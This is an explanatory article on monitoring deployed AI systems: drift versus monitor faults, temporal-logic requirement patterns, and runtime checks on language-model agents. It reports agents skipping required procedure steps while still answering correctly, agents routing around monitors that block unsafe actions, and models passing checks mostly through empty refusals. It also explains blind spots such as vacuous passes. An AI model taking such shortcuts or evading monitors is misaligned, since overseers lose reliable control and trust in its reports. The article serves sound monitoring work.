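# Writing checkable monitoring requirements for deployed AI systems, and telling drift from monitor faults

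## What a monitor sees, and the three things that can change

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting records from it while it serves real users and checking them against stated expectations. Tests before release cover only part of what happens afterwards, because users send inputs that no tester tried, suppliers update their models, and the right answer to a question can change while the model stays the same. Engineers monitor ordinary software through response times, error rates and crashes. An AI system needs other checks too, because it can keep running, reply promptly and return well-formed text while its answers get worse.

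A running system emits records called telemetry, which include events, inputs, outputs, scores, versions and timings. A monitor is a program that reads these records as a time-ordered sequence, called a trace, and checks properties against it while the system runs. A property is a statement about a trace that a program can find true, false or not yet decided. For example, "This message gets a reply within 30 seconds" is still undecided ten seconds after the message arrives if no reply has come. It becomes true if a reply arrives at second 12, and false if 30 seconds pass without one. "The assistant is helpful" is not a property until someone specifies which records would count for or against it.

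Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification, a name that goes back to a workshop in 2001. Typically an engineer writes the property in a formal language, a tool translates it into a small state machine, and the running system feeds its events to that machine, which returns a verdict. Runtime verification examines only the execution that took place, whereas model checking, an older technique, explores every behaviour that a mathematical model of a program allows. Runtime verification therefore works on systems far too large to model, but it covers less. A monitor can establish that a refund went out yesterday without an identity check, but finding no such refund yesterday doesn't prove that there will be none tomorrow. The verdict is also based only on the trace, the recorded sequence of events, so a faulty trace gives a faulty verdict. A property can even count as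 satisfied because the events it mentions never reached the log (a vacuous pass).

### A support assistant with a falling score

The example from here on is a customer-support assistant, with invented numbers. The assistant runs on a large language model and handles 10,000 conversations a day. A program draws 500 of them at random and sends them to a judge, a second language model that scores the assistant's answers from 0 to 1. The mean score has been 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across conversations, but one day the mean is 0.78.

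Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the 500 scores are independent, the daily mean has a standard error of 0.20/√500, or about 0.009, and the drop of 0.04 is more than four times that. So something changed, and it helps to list what the mean depends on before guessing the cause.

Call the reported score S(P, f, m). P is the stream of inputs together with their right answers, f is the model, and m is the measuring chain: the logger, the sampling program, the judge and the query that computes the mean. If every conversation has the same chance of entering the sample, then

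S(P, f, m) = E[ m(x, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Here x is what the customer writes, y is the right answer, f(x) is the assistant's reply, and m(x, f(x)) is the score the chain reports for that reply. E is the average over conversations and over the assistant's randomness, since the same message can produce different replies on different runs.

The right answer y does not appear in m because the judge in this example sees the question and the reply but not y. The company cares instead about Q(P, f) = E[ q(x, f(x), y) ], where q is how good the reply is given the right answer. It uses S as a proxy for Q because it can compute S every day but usually cannot compute Q.

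### Changes in the inputs and the right answers

The stream P is a joint distribution over inputs x and correct answers y, and it factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). In each standard kind of drift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, with p(y|x) unchanged. Suppose 80% of conversations are routine delivery questions and 20% are billing disputes. The assistant averages 0.86 on delivery questions and 0.66 on disputes, so the overall mean is 0.82. After a price rise, disputes make up 40% of conversations and the mean falls to 0.78, although the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before.

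Label shift is a change in p(y), the mix of right answers, with p(x|y) unchanged. For example, a faulty batch of kettles raises the share of conversations in which the right outcome is a refund from 5% to 15%, while customers who are owed a refund still describe the problem in the same words. The mix of messages changes, as in covariate shift, but p(y|x) changes too, because p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x) by Bayes' rule. A refund is now the right response to an ambiguous message such as "my kettle won't turn on" more often than it used to be, so a model that learned the old proportions will offer too few refunds.

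Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), meaning the same input now has a different right answer. If the company cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, the correct reply to "can I send this back after three weeks?" changes from yes to no, and an assistant that keeps answering yes is now wrong. A judge that hasn't been given the new policy may score the wrong answer as highly as before. Because y does not appear in m, S depends on P only through p(x), so a pure change in p(y|x) leaves S unchanged while Q falls. S will move only if someone gives the judge the new policy or customers start complaining in the chat, which changes p(x).

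These terms are less settled than the definitions above suggest. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. They distinguish real drift, a change in p(y|x), from virtual drift, a change in p(x), and note that some writers use "concept drift" only for real drift, as the definition above does. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) use "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions and equate this with a shift in prior probabilities. But a shift in the predictions, f(x), is different from a shift in the right answers, y, and the log contains the predictions but few of the right answers.

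Hinder and colleagues define drift formally, in a way that a program can test. Let D_t be the distribution of the data at time t, and draw two observation times T and S′ at random. The process has drift if D_T and D_S′ differ with probability greater than zero. Equivalently, there is no drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of their arrival time. Similarly, real drift is absent exactly when y is independent of time given x. A drift detector can therefore test whether a record's timestamp carries any information about its contents.

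They include the distribution of observation times because a definition of drift that compares the items in a sample can give different answers for the same source and period, depending on how often one samples. A support team that scores only office-hours conversations could miss a change confined to the night shift.

Drift also varies in timing. It can be abrupt, as with the new return policy. In incremental drift, the distribution shifts smoothly, whereas in gradual drift, data comes from both the old and new distributions for a while, in changing proportions. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as when messages about unwanted presents fill the queue every January. Compared with a baseline taken in November, the January change would look like a fault every year.

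From here on, "drift" has a narrower meaning than in the work of Hinder and colleagues, who list three origins of drift: the observed process, its environment, and the sensors that record it. A decaying sensor changes the distribution of the recorded data, so it meets their definition, and a test of independence from time will flag it like any other change. Separate terms help someone who has to decide whether to repair the model or the instrument. "Drift" will mean a real change in the inputs, in the right answers for given inputs, or in the model's behaviour. A "monitor fault" is a change or failure in whatever produces the measurements.

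### Changes in the model and faults in the measuring chain

The f in the formula covers the whole assistant, including its language model, the standing instructions in its prompt, the help pages it retrieves and the tools it calls. So f changes when the supplier replaces the model without changing the product name, when a colleague rewrites a line of the prompt, or when the order-lookup tool starts returning empty results.

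The borders between P, f and m need care. In the return policy example, the policy itself belongs to P because it determines the right answer. The help page where the assistant reads the policy belongs to f. If the judge has its own copy, that copy belongs to m. A single business decision can therefore change all three, quite possibly on three different days. A change in one can also cause a change in another. If a new model writes curt replies, customers will send more follow-up questions, so the change in f also changes P.

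Monitor faults come in several forms, and four of them recur in later sections.

A stuck sensor keeps reporting the same value whatever happens. It might be a factory thermometer stuck at 71.3 degrees, and the equivalent in the support assistant could be a cache that keeps returning old scores. The mean then stays at 0.82 however much the assistant deteriorates, so the fault raises no alarm and also suppresses the alarms that drift should raise.

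Lost log records distort the sample. Suppose routine questions come mostly through the company's mobile app, and the app's logger starts dropping records. Once five in every eight routine conversations are missing from the log, disputes make up 40% of what remains. The mean of 500 sampled scores is then 0.78, the same as after the price rise, although the real mix of questions has not changed.

A changed judge applies a different standard to the same replies. If the supplier updates the judge model and the new version scores them 0.04 lower on average, the update alone accounts for the drop.

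A wrong query misreports sound data. Suppose 24 of the 500 calls to the judge time out, and the query counts each missing score as zero. The mean falls from 0.82 to 476 × 0.82 / 500 = 0.78. The standard deviation would also rise, from 0.20 to about 0.26, but only someone who kept the individual scores could notice.

Since quite different changes end in the same reported number, an alarm on S alone cannot identify its cause.

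### What is known about monitoring in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare this picture with what practitioners report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the document gives a total of more than 250. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into themes, and the team sorted passages from 87 papers into the same themes.

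Detecting drift is one of the barriers. Participants asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and what happens to drift monitoring when a team keeps intervening in response to the monitor. They also asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds for deviation from it. Much of this difficulty comes from the lack of ground truth, the known right answers (y in the notation above) against which to check outputs. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

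Fragmented logging was a separate barrier for participants. The parts of an AI system often run on different machines or at different companies, which made the logs hard to bring together. One participant thought teams should look harder at what their existing telemetry reveals about usage.

This is evidence about what informed people find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitors fail or show which remedy works. The point about logging has the least support, because it falls under operational monitoring, which accounted for a comparatively small share of both the workshop remarks and the literature.

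Some counts come from a literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026). They call it "multivocal" because it covers gray literature, such as product websites and preprints, as well as academic publications. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 7,186 items. Removing duplicates left 6,860, screening titles and abstracts left 314, and reading those in full left 60. They added 34 more by following citations. Of the final 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are gray, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. Two authors independently screened every candidate but did not measure their agreement, and they then divided the sources between them to extract the data. They did not grade the sources for quality.

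Naveed and colleagues find that monitoring relies on proxies. Teams watch the distributions of inputs and predictions, threshold violations, latency and, for generative systems, a judge's scores. Only two of the 94 sources report monitoring concept drift. Naveed and colleagues also point out that a shift in the input distribution doesn't necessarily make performance worse, and that the model may no longer be correct even if the distribution is stable.

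The figure of two is easy to overinterpret. The review included only approaches with some tie to practitioners or real deployment, so the count reflects what people report running and leaves out methods that researchers had tried only on benchmarks. Many of the sources also monitor accuracy against outcomes, which would reveal concept drift under another name once the outcomes arrived. Still, the formula for S would lead us to expect the imbalance, because inputs and replies are logged immediately, while right answers come late or never.

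Teams also depend on proxies when no language model is involved. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, largely the same team as the 2026 review, covered 100 formal and 36 gray studies and excluded language models. Naveed and colleagues observed that teams fall back on shifts in data and predictions because labels are often missing at runtime. Scarce labels were a motive for monitoring in 8% of cases in the gray literature and 3% in the formal literature, and they suggest that academic work often assumes labels that practitioners do not have. As language models spread, teams added the judge's score to the older proxies, but the evidence for it is weak so far. Of the 50 sources on generative AI in the 2026 review, 46 are gray literature and 33 are tool websites.

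The difficulty reported most often in the 2026 review is finding the root cause of a problem across the parts of a system, which appears in 31 sources. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The review sorts the objects of monitoring into five layers: data preparation, inference, agent behaviour, serving infrastructure, and the surrounding application. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. The measuring chain m is not one of these layers, although the review lists the testing and versioning of monitors among the open problems.

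### What to record

Choices made before the first alarm determine whether anyone can later tell changes in P, f and m apart. Naveed and colleagues recommend shared identifiers that follow a request through data transformations, model calls, retrieval, tool use and downstream outcomes. The rest of the list below follows from the formula, because finding out which argument of S changed requires holding the others fixed, or at least knowing when they changed.

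| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Joining the message, model call, tool calls, reply and score into one history |
| Event time and arrival time | Telling a late event from a late record |
| Versions of model, prompt and judge | Comparing the date of each deliberate change with the date of the drop |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Locating a bad answer in the model or in the data a tool gave it |
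| Stored inputs and outputs | Sending old messages to the current model, or old replies to the current judge |
| Individual scores and failed judge calls | Recomputing the mean and finding errors in the query |
| Heartbeats | Telling a quiet hour from a dead logger |

Of the two timestamps, event time is when something happened, and arrival time is when its record reached the log. If a customer writes at 23:58 and the record arrives at 00:07, a query that groups by arrival time assigns the conversation to the wrong day. If the record of the reply arrives before the record of the question, the trace shows the answer before the question. Better engineering reduces these delays but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and colleagues cite work by Biswas on multi-agent systems, where communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

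A heartbeat is a small record that a component emits at fixed intervals, say once a minute, whether or not it has any work. If the heartbeats stop, the absence of new records in the log is due to a fault rather than a lack of work. Heartbeats are more useful when they carry a count. When the mobile logger was failing, the assistant handled 10,000 conversations and the log received 5,000, but the sampling program still drew its 500, so the scores didn't look incomplete. If the assistant had sent a running count of conversations over a separate route, the count would have revealed the missing records within minutes. It would not reveal a cache that returns stale scores, because every component is still running and every record arrives.

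Version numbers record only declared changes, and a supplier may alter a hosted model or judge without changing its name. Stored inputs and outputs help detect such changes. If last month's replies are on file, an engineer can rescore them with today's judge and compare the results with last month's scores. An engineer who has only the old scores cannot make this comparison.

Storing this data is also the most expensive item on the list and the most likely to raise legal objections. Support conversations contain names, addresses and complaints about money. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya on activity logs containing personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent. Ten sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report privacy and data governance as an obstacle to monitoring. A company might reasonably keep the full text of the 500 scored conversations, with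 personal details removed, and only identifiers, times and versions for the other 9,500. But nobody could then draw a fresh sample from the day of the drop to check whether the original sample was skewed. Whichever records the company keeps, it has to start while the score is still 0.82, because a comparison needs records from before the change.

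## Writing requirements on the order and timing of events

Besides recording events, someone has to state which sequences of events are acceptable. A support manager might say that every customer gets a reply, that nobody gets a refund without an identity check, and that the assistant stays silent once a human colleague has taken over. These are all requirements on the order of events, but they leave out details that a program needs, such as whether one reply covers three messages sent in a row, or whether the assistant stays silent for good if the colleague never hands the conversation back.

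Engineers who verify hardware and communication protocols write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. It is precise, but hard to write and read. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) give the example of a requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The formula for this requirement contains five nested "until" operators. To make such requirements easier to write, they compiled a catalogue of specification patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the events and a fixed formal meaning. An engineer picks a template by its purpose, fills in the blanks and copies the formula.

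### The catalogue and its evidence

The catalogue has eight patterns. In the table, P and S stand for events or conditions.

| Pattern | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Absence | P never occurs |
| Universality | P holds throughout |
| Existence | P occurs at least once |
| Bounded existence | P occurs exactly, at least or at most k times |
| Precedence | P occurs only if S has occurred first |
| Response | Whenever P occurs, S follows |
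| Precedence chain | Precedence between sequences of events |
| Response chain | Response between sequences of events |

Each pattern applies over a scope, the part of the trace in which it must hold. The scope can be the whole trace (global), the part before an event R, the part after an event Q, every stretch between Q and R, or every stretch after Q until R. The last two differ only when R never arrives. Suppose the assistant must stay silent between a handover to a colleague (Q) and the colleague handing back (R). If the colleague never hands back, the "between" scope doesn't require any silence after the handover, while "after Q until R" requires it to the end of the trace.

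To find out whether real requirements fit so few patterns, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The specifications covered hardware protocols, avionics, operating systems, databases and several other fields. They classified the specifications by hand and matched 511 (92%) to a pattern, including 245 to response, 119 to universality and 85 to absence. About 80% of the specifications had the global scope.

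The people who built the catalogue, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications in the sample, so the sample was not independent of them. They wrote 165 of these before the catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. All 139 later ones fitted a pattern, and 33% of them used a scope other than global, against 5% of the earlier ones, so the catalogue may well have changed what people wrote. About ten specifications in the sample were plainly wrong, and Dwyer and colleagues counted these as matches when the writer's intention was clear and fitted a pattern. They acknowledge having only anecdotal evidence that patterns make specifications quicker to write or more often correct.

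The survey is even less informative about AI telemetry. Its specifications were for tools that check finite models of designed systems, where most requirements concern order or occurrence, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of the expectations about a deployed language model do. The reviews by Naveed and colleagues suggest that the share is modest, since the teams they describe mostly watch distributions, thresholds and scores.

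### From patterns to formulas

The catalogue gives its formulas in several notations, including linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position.

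- G p, "always p": p is true at this position and at every later one.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true at this position or at some later one.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that.
- p W q, "p weak until q": as above, except that q may never come, in which case p must stay true throughout.

For the global scope, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page on the catalogue's website, gives these formulas:

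Absence of P: G ¬P

S precedes P: ¬P W S

S responds to P: G(P → F S)

The precedence formula needs the weak until because the strong version, ¬refund U check, would require an identity check in every conversation, including those in which the customer only asks when a parcel will arrive. Scopes make the formulas longer. For instance, absence of P after Q until R is G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)).

Choosing a pattern by its name can produce the wrong formula. "No refund before an identity check" calls for the precedence pattern, ¬refund W check, which fails as soon as a refund comes first, whether or not a check follows. The wording sounds like the absence pattern with the scope "before R", which gives F check → (¬refund U check). That formula restricts refunds only if a check eventually occurs, so a conversation with a refund and no check satisfies it.

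A tool can also generate one in place of the other. *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019) is a bug report by fortiss, a German research institute, on its own modelling tool. For absence before R, the tool generated F P → (¬P U R), with P where the first R should be. This is equivalent to ¬P W R by the definition of weak until, so users who asked for absence got precedence, a stricter property. The same error in universality could let violations pass. Instead of F R → (P U R), the tool generated F P → (P U R), which holds whenever P is never true. A team that required the order-lookup tool to be available until the conversation closed would have seen a pass even if the order-lookup tool was down throughout. This monitor fault is in the monitor's logic, so perfect telemetry would not prevent it.

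### Adding deadlines

The patterns in the 1999 catalogue set no time limits, so "S responds to P" allows any delay, which is rarely what a support manager means. Konrad and Cheng (2005), in *Real-time specification patterns*, added timed patterns after analysing the timing requirements of several industrial embedded systems. The most useful one here is bounded response. An entry in another online catalogue, *Bounded Response*, gives the formula G(P → F≤τ S), meaning that whenever P holds, S holds within the next τ time units. Its example is a machine that must inform the user within 11 time units of starting to assume a malfunction. Ge, Pantel and Dal Zilio (2017), in *User-Level Property Patterns Verification*, also list bounded recurrence, which suits a heartbeat because it requires an event at least once in every period of a given length.

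A tool may not be able to check every pattern in a catalogue. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL* (Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues, 2022) starts from a later catalogue by Autili and colleagues. Of that catalogue's 58 patterns, 18 cover order and occurrence and 19 cover real time, and with five scopes each these make 185 variants. UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for timed systems, could express four of the 185 directly. For the others, an engineer had to build an observer, a small state machine that runs beside the model and enters an error state when the property fails. Vogel and colleagues wrote a generator that builds these observers automatically. Anyone choosing a runtime monitor should likewise find out which patterns it can check, in which scopes, and with or without deadlines.

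### Four requirements for the support assistant

With patterns and deadlines available, the support team can turn its sentences into formulas. Times are in seconds.

| Requirement | Pattern and scope | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before an identity check | Precedence, global | ¬refund W check |
| Every customer message gets a reply within 30 seconds | Bounded response, global | G(message → F≤30 reply) |
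| After a handover, the assistant sends nothing until the colleague hands back | Absence, after Q until R | G((handover ∧ ¬handback) → (¬reply W handback)) |
| At most one refund in a conversation | Bounded existence, global | G(count(refund) ≤ 1) |

"Global" here means one whole conversation, so the monitor must first use the identifiers in the log to separate the conversations. If it treated all 10,000 conversations as one trace, the day's first identity check would satisfy the requirement for every later refund that day.

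The event names need definitions too. "Check" has to mean a check that the customer passed. "Refund" should mean a call to the payment tool, because the assistant can write "I have refunded you" without having done so. As Dwyer and colleagues point out, a response formula does not pair events one to one, so a single reply satisfies the requirement for every message then waiting. If each message needs its own answer, the reply record must include the identifier of the message it answers.

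The last row uses a counter because the catalogue's formula for bounded existence counts how often P becomes true after being false. In a log with one event per record, the formula would count two refunds in adjacent records as one. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write such limits with a counter in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, checks temporal rules against the tool calls of a language-model agent, a program in which the model chooses which tools to call.

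Two of the four requirements also conflict. If a customer writes just after a handover and the colleague keeps the conversation for more than 30 seconds, one rule requires the assistant to reply and the other forbids it. ContrAgent tests whether all the rules in a library can hold together, but that test would not reveal this conflict, because a conversation without a handover satisfies all four formulas. A test for this conflict has to include a long handover with a customer waiting for a reply. The two rules become compatible if a reply from either the assistant or the colleague satisfies the 30-second rule, and the silence rule applies only to the assistant's replies.

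### A monitor at work, and why it needs a third verdict

Here is one conversation in six records, with the verdicts that a monitor would hold after reading each record.

| Time | Event | No refund before a check | Reply within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | message | undecided | undecided, reply due by 10:02:35 |
| 10:02:07 | order lookup | undecided | undecided, reply due by 10:02:35 |
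| 10:02:31 | check | true | undecided, reply due by 10:02:35 |
| 10:02:33 | refund | true | undecided, reply due by 10:02:35 |
| 10:02:34 | reply | true | undecided, nothing due |
| 10:06:00 | conversation closed | true | true |

The monitor for the refund rule is a machine with three states. It starts in "no check yet". A check moves it to "satisfied", a refund moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves the state unchanged. Once the monitor reaches "satisfied" or "violated", it stays there. If the refund had come at 10:02:31 and the check two seconds later, the verdict would have become false at the refund, and the late check would not have changed it.

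A monitor reads only the beginning of a trace, so it can report "true" only if every possible continuation satisfies the property, and "false" only if every continuation violates it. Otherwise the right verdict is "undecided". A monitor with just two verdicts would have to report one of them at 10:02:05. Reporting "false" would raise an alarm for every new message, and reporting "true" would count an unanswered message as answered. Xiao and colleagues divide "undecided" according to whether the trace would satisfy the property if it stopped now. This is why the last column differs between 10:02:33, when a reply is outstanding, and 10:02:34, when none is.

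Without its deadline, the reply rule would be G(message → F reply), and no finite trace could refute it. Even if a message has waited for a week, the next record could be a reply, so the monitor can't report "false". It can't report "true" either, because the next record could be a message that never gets an answer. The verdict would stay undecided however long the log ran. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) treat it as well established in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* that a running system's trace is not enough to check some specifications adequately.

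A deadline partly solves this problem. Once 30 seconds have passed without a reply, the verdict is permanently false, whatever happens later. But the monitor also needs its own timer, because a monitor that updates only when a record arrives can't detect that 10:02:35 has passed if none arrives.

The other remedy is to settle open-ended obligations when the trace ends. ContrAgent keeps such an obligation pending during the session. At the end it notifies the agent of what is still due and records a failure if the agent does not comply. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that also checks agents' tool calls and likewise checks such rules only on the completed trace. This works for conversations that close, but it doesn't help the customer waiting in the meantime, and it depends on the closing record reaching the log.

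### Passing because nothing happened

Suppose the logger stops working at midnight. No messages reach the log, and G(message → F≤30 reply) holds all day, because "if a message arrives, a reply follows" cannot fail when no message arrives. The dashboard shows 100% compliance. This is the vacuous pass described in the previous section. The patterns allow it because Dwyer and colleagues define scopes so that a specification is true if the events that delimit its scope never occur.

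An empty log satisfies any property built on the absence, universality, precedence, response or chain patterns, which together account for 484 of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey. Of the main patterns, only existence in the global scope fails on an empty log. This isn't a problem in model checking, where the tool explores a model of the system and doesn't depend on a logger that could fail. In monitoring, a log could be empty because no events occurred or because the instrumentation failed.

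Each such property therefore needs a companion property that fails when no events arrive. For a logger that should emit a heartbeat every minute, the companion is the bounded recurrence G(F≤60 heartbeat), perhaps with a few seconds' allowance for delay. The program that checks it must run on a separate timer and not depend on the logger. When the heartbeats stop, the monitor should withdraw its verdict on replies for that period and report that it has no evidence. It should also report how often the triggering event occurred, because "no late replies" is a pass whether there were 14,000 messages or none, and with none it is no evidence that replies are on time.

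The heartbeat has to travel by the same route as the records it is meant to check. In the earlier example of the failing mobile logger, a heartbeat from the central server would have looked healthy throughout the failure, so each source needs its own heartbeat and count.

Heartbeats do not help when the log works but the system avoids the situation that the rule covers. Elkoussy and Perez found this in a test of 160 questions about 16 collections of Python code. Their rule was that every file path, identifier and number in an answer must have appeared in the output of some tool, so that a model could not answer from memory. A stricter prompt told the models to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse. For the model Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of answers were both correct and within the rule. Across the models, most of the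 additional passes were refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to verify. A heartbeat would have arrived on time in every run. The rule also needs a requirement that at least some answers contain a checkable claim, or a limit on the refusal rate.

### Lost, late and out-of-order records

A log that loses a few records causes more confusion than one that stops recording entirely. If the check at 10:02:31 were missing from the six-record conversation, the monitor would find a refund with no check before it and report a violation that never happened. In another conversation, where the assistant did skip the check, losing the refund record would hide a real violation.

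How far to trust a verdict on an incomplete log depends on the pattern. For absence in the global scope, missing records can hide a violation but can't create one, so an alarm is reliable if the records in the log are genuine, but a pass may be wrong. For global existence, one recorded occurrence is enough for a pass, but a failure may only mean that the record is missing. For precedence and response, missing records can cause both false alarms and false passes. For example, if every customer message must get a reply, losing the record of a reply causes a false alarm, while losing the record of a message can hide a customer who got no answer.

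A monitor can still reach some firm conclusions if it can locate the gaps in the log. Each source can number its records, so that a jump from 2 to 4 shows that record 3 is missing. The monitor then evaluates the requirement for every event that could fill the gap and gives a verdict only when the results all agree. Suppose the log shows a refund with no earlier check. If the gap comes before the refund, the missing record may have been the check, so the verdict is undecided. If the gap comes after the refund, the missing record can't be an earlier check, so the violation is certain.

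Knowing the source of a missing record narrows the possibilities further. If the order-lookup service wrote the record, the record cannot have been a check or a refund, and the monitor can ignore the gap. The same method gives "undecided" for a log that has lost all its records, where the plain formula gives a pass.

Late records can reverse the apparent order of events. The identity service may have logged its check at 10:02:31, but if the record arrives at 10:02:40, a monitor that processes records in order of arrival may read the refund first. Sorting by event time prevents this only if the monitor waits long enough for late records. A wait of one minute delays every alarm by a minute, and a record that takes two minutes still arrives too late. The team can choose the wait by comparing arrival times with event times in its own logs to see how late records usually are.

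Sorting also assumes that the clocks agree. If the clocks of the identity service and the payment service can differ by three seconds, a check at 10:02:31 and a refund at 10:02:33 could have happened in either order. Likewise, a measured reply time of 29 seconds could be anything from 26 to 32, so a monitor that allows for this difference would leave the 30-second rule undecided. For the refund rule, the monitor can avoid comparing times by looking in the refund record for the identifier of the check that authorised it, provided that the payment tool accepts only the identifier of a check that is already complete.

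Research on distributed systems offers limited help. In a 2018 survey, Sánchez and colleagues list clock skew, incomplete logs and disagreeing sources as open difficulties. They also note that most work on monitoring distributed systems assumes that machines do not crash and that messages are not corrupted, lost, duplicated or reordered. Some of these gaps may have narrowed since then.

It is better to check an irreversible action, such as a refund, before it takes effect than to rely on the log. In the agent design of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a single program, the runtime, finds the tool calls in the model's output, passes them to the tools and returns the results to the model. A monitor in the runtime receives one agent's calls in their actual order, before they take effect, so it can block the refund.

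### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Several groups now apply temporal rules to agents, mostly at this tool-call boundary. AgentLTL records each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position. Its rules can also range over values in the trace, as in "every file that the agent reads, it eventually writes back". Each rule carries a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

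C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules).

If a procedure has a total weight of 46.5 and a run breaks rules weighing 9.3, the score is 0.8. The scoring doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same score.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with 2 to 50 required tool calls per task and 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a". Without intervention, mean compliance ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model was weakest on order. Between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence passed, compared with at least 86% of the checks on how often the agent called each tool.

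Models often gave correct answers without following the correct procedure, or followed the procedure and answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874 but gave the right answer in 43% of runs. A monitor that scores only final answers would miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shortcuts. In the support assistant, such a shortcut could be issuing a correct refund without an identity check. The gap may be a different size in real work. The program that generated each task also derived the task's rules from a single reference run, so a model could lose marks for taking a different but harmless route.

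Elkoussy and Perez also used the rules to intervene. In one setting, the monitor blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended a run after three violations of the same rule. They describe this as the worst setting for four models, but by the scores in their table it was the worst for three. Ending a run early prevents the agent from recovering from a mistake, and in a real system it can leave a transaction half finished.

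The results for ContrAgent look better. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service. With no procedure in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly avoided 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Two of the three researchers belong to Sponsio Labs, and the implementation was developed from that company's software, so an independent replication would be useful.

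Agents can also fail to complete tasks safely even when a monitor blocks most unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Gaps in a rule library matter more than errors in reading the trace. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs and caught 75.1% of them. When they gave the monitor the correct value for the most influential event, whether the final action had succeeded, the figure rose only to 75.4%. The rest got through because no rule covered what the agent had done. For another benchmark, they wrote 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and call order, and omitted every rule that needed facts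 from the company's database. In the support assistant, the rule "the refund goes to the card that paid for the order" could easily be left out for the same reason.

Including too many rules can also give misleading results. One of the 37 rules forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, broke it in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. As a result, its rate of completing a task in all four attempts without breaking any rule was 0% in all three areas tested. Excluding that rule, the rates were 59%, 26% and 19%.

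Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in the field concerned to write the rules for a deployed system, but did not study how well they do it. Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from policy documents, and people inspected the drafts. Dantas and colleagues report evidence that such inspection is necessary. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Planning languages describe actions and goals, not the order of logged events, so these figures suggest that translations into LTL may also be unreliable but don't estimate how often they would be wrong. Dantas and colleagues give most of the main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty.

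For the support team, the manager could sensibly choose from plain-language templates while an engineer maps the event names to log records. Before the rule goes live, both should look at a handful of short traces, some good and some bad, and agree on the verdict for each. One trace should contain a refund with no check at all, because "absence before" and "precedence" give different verdicts on it.

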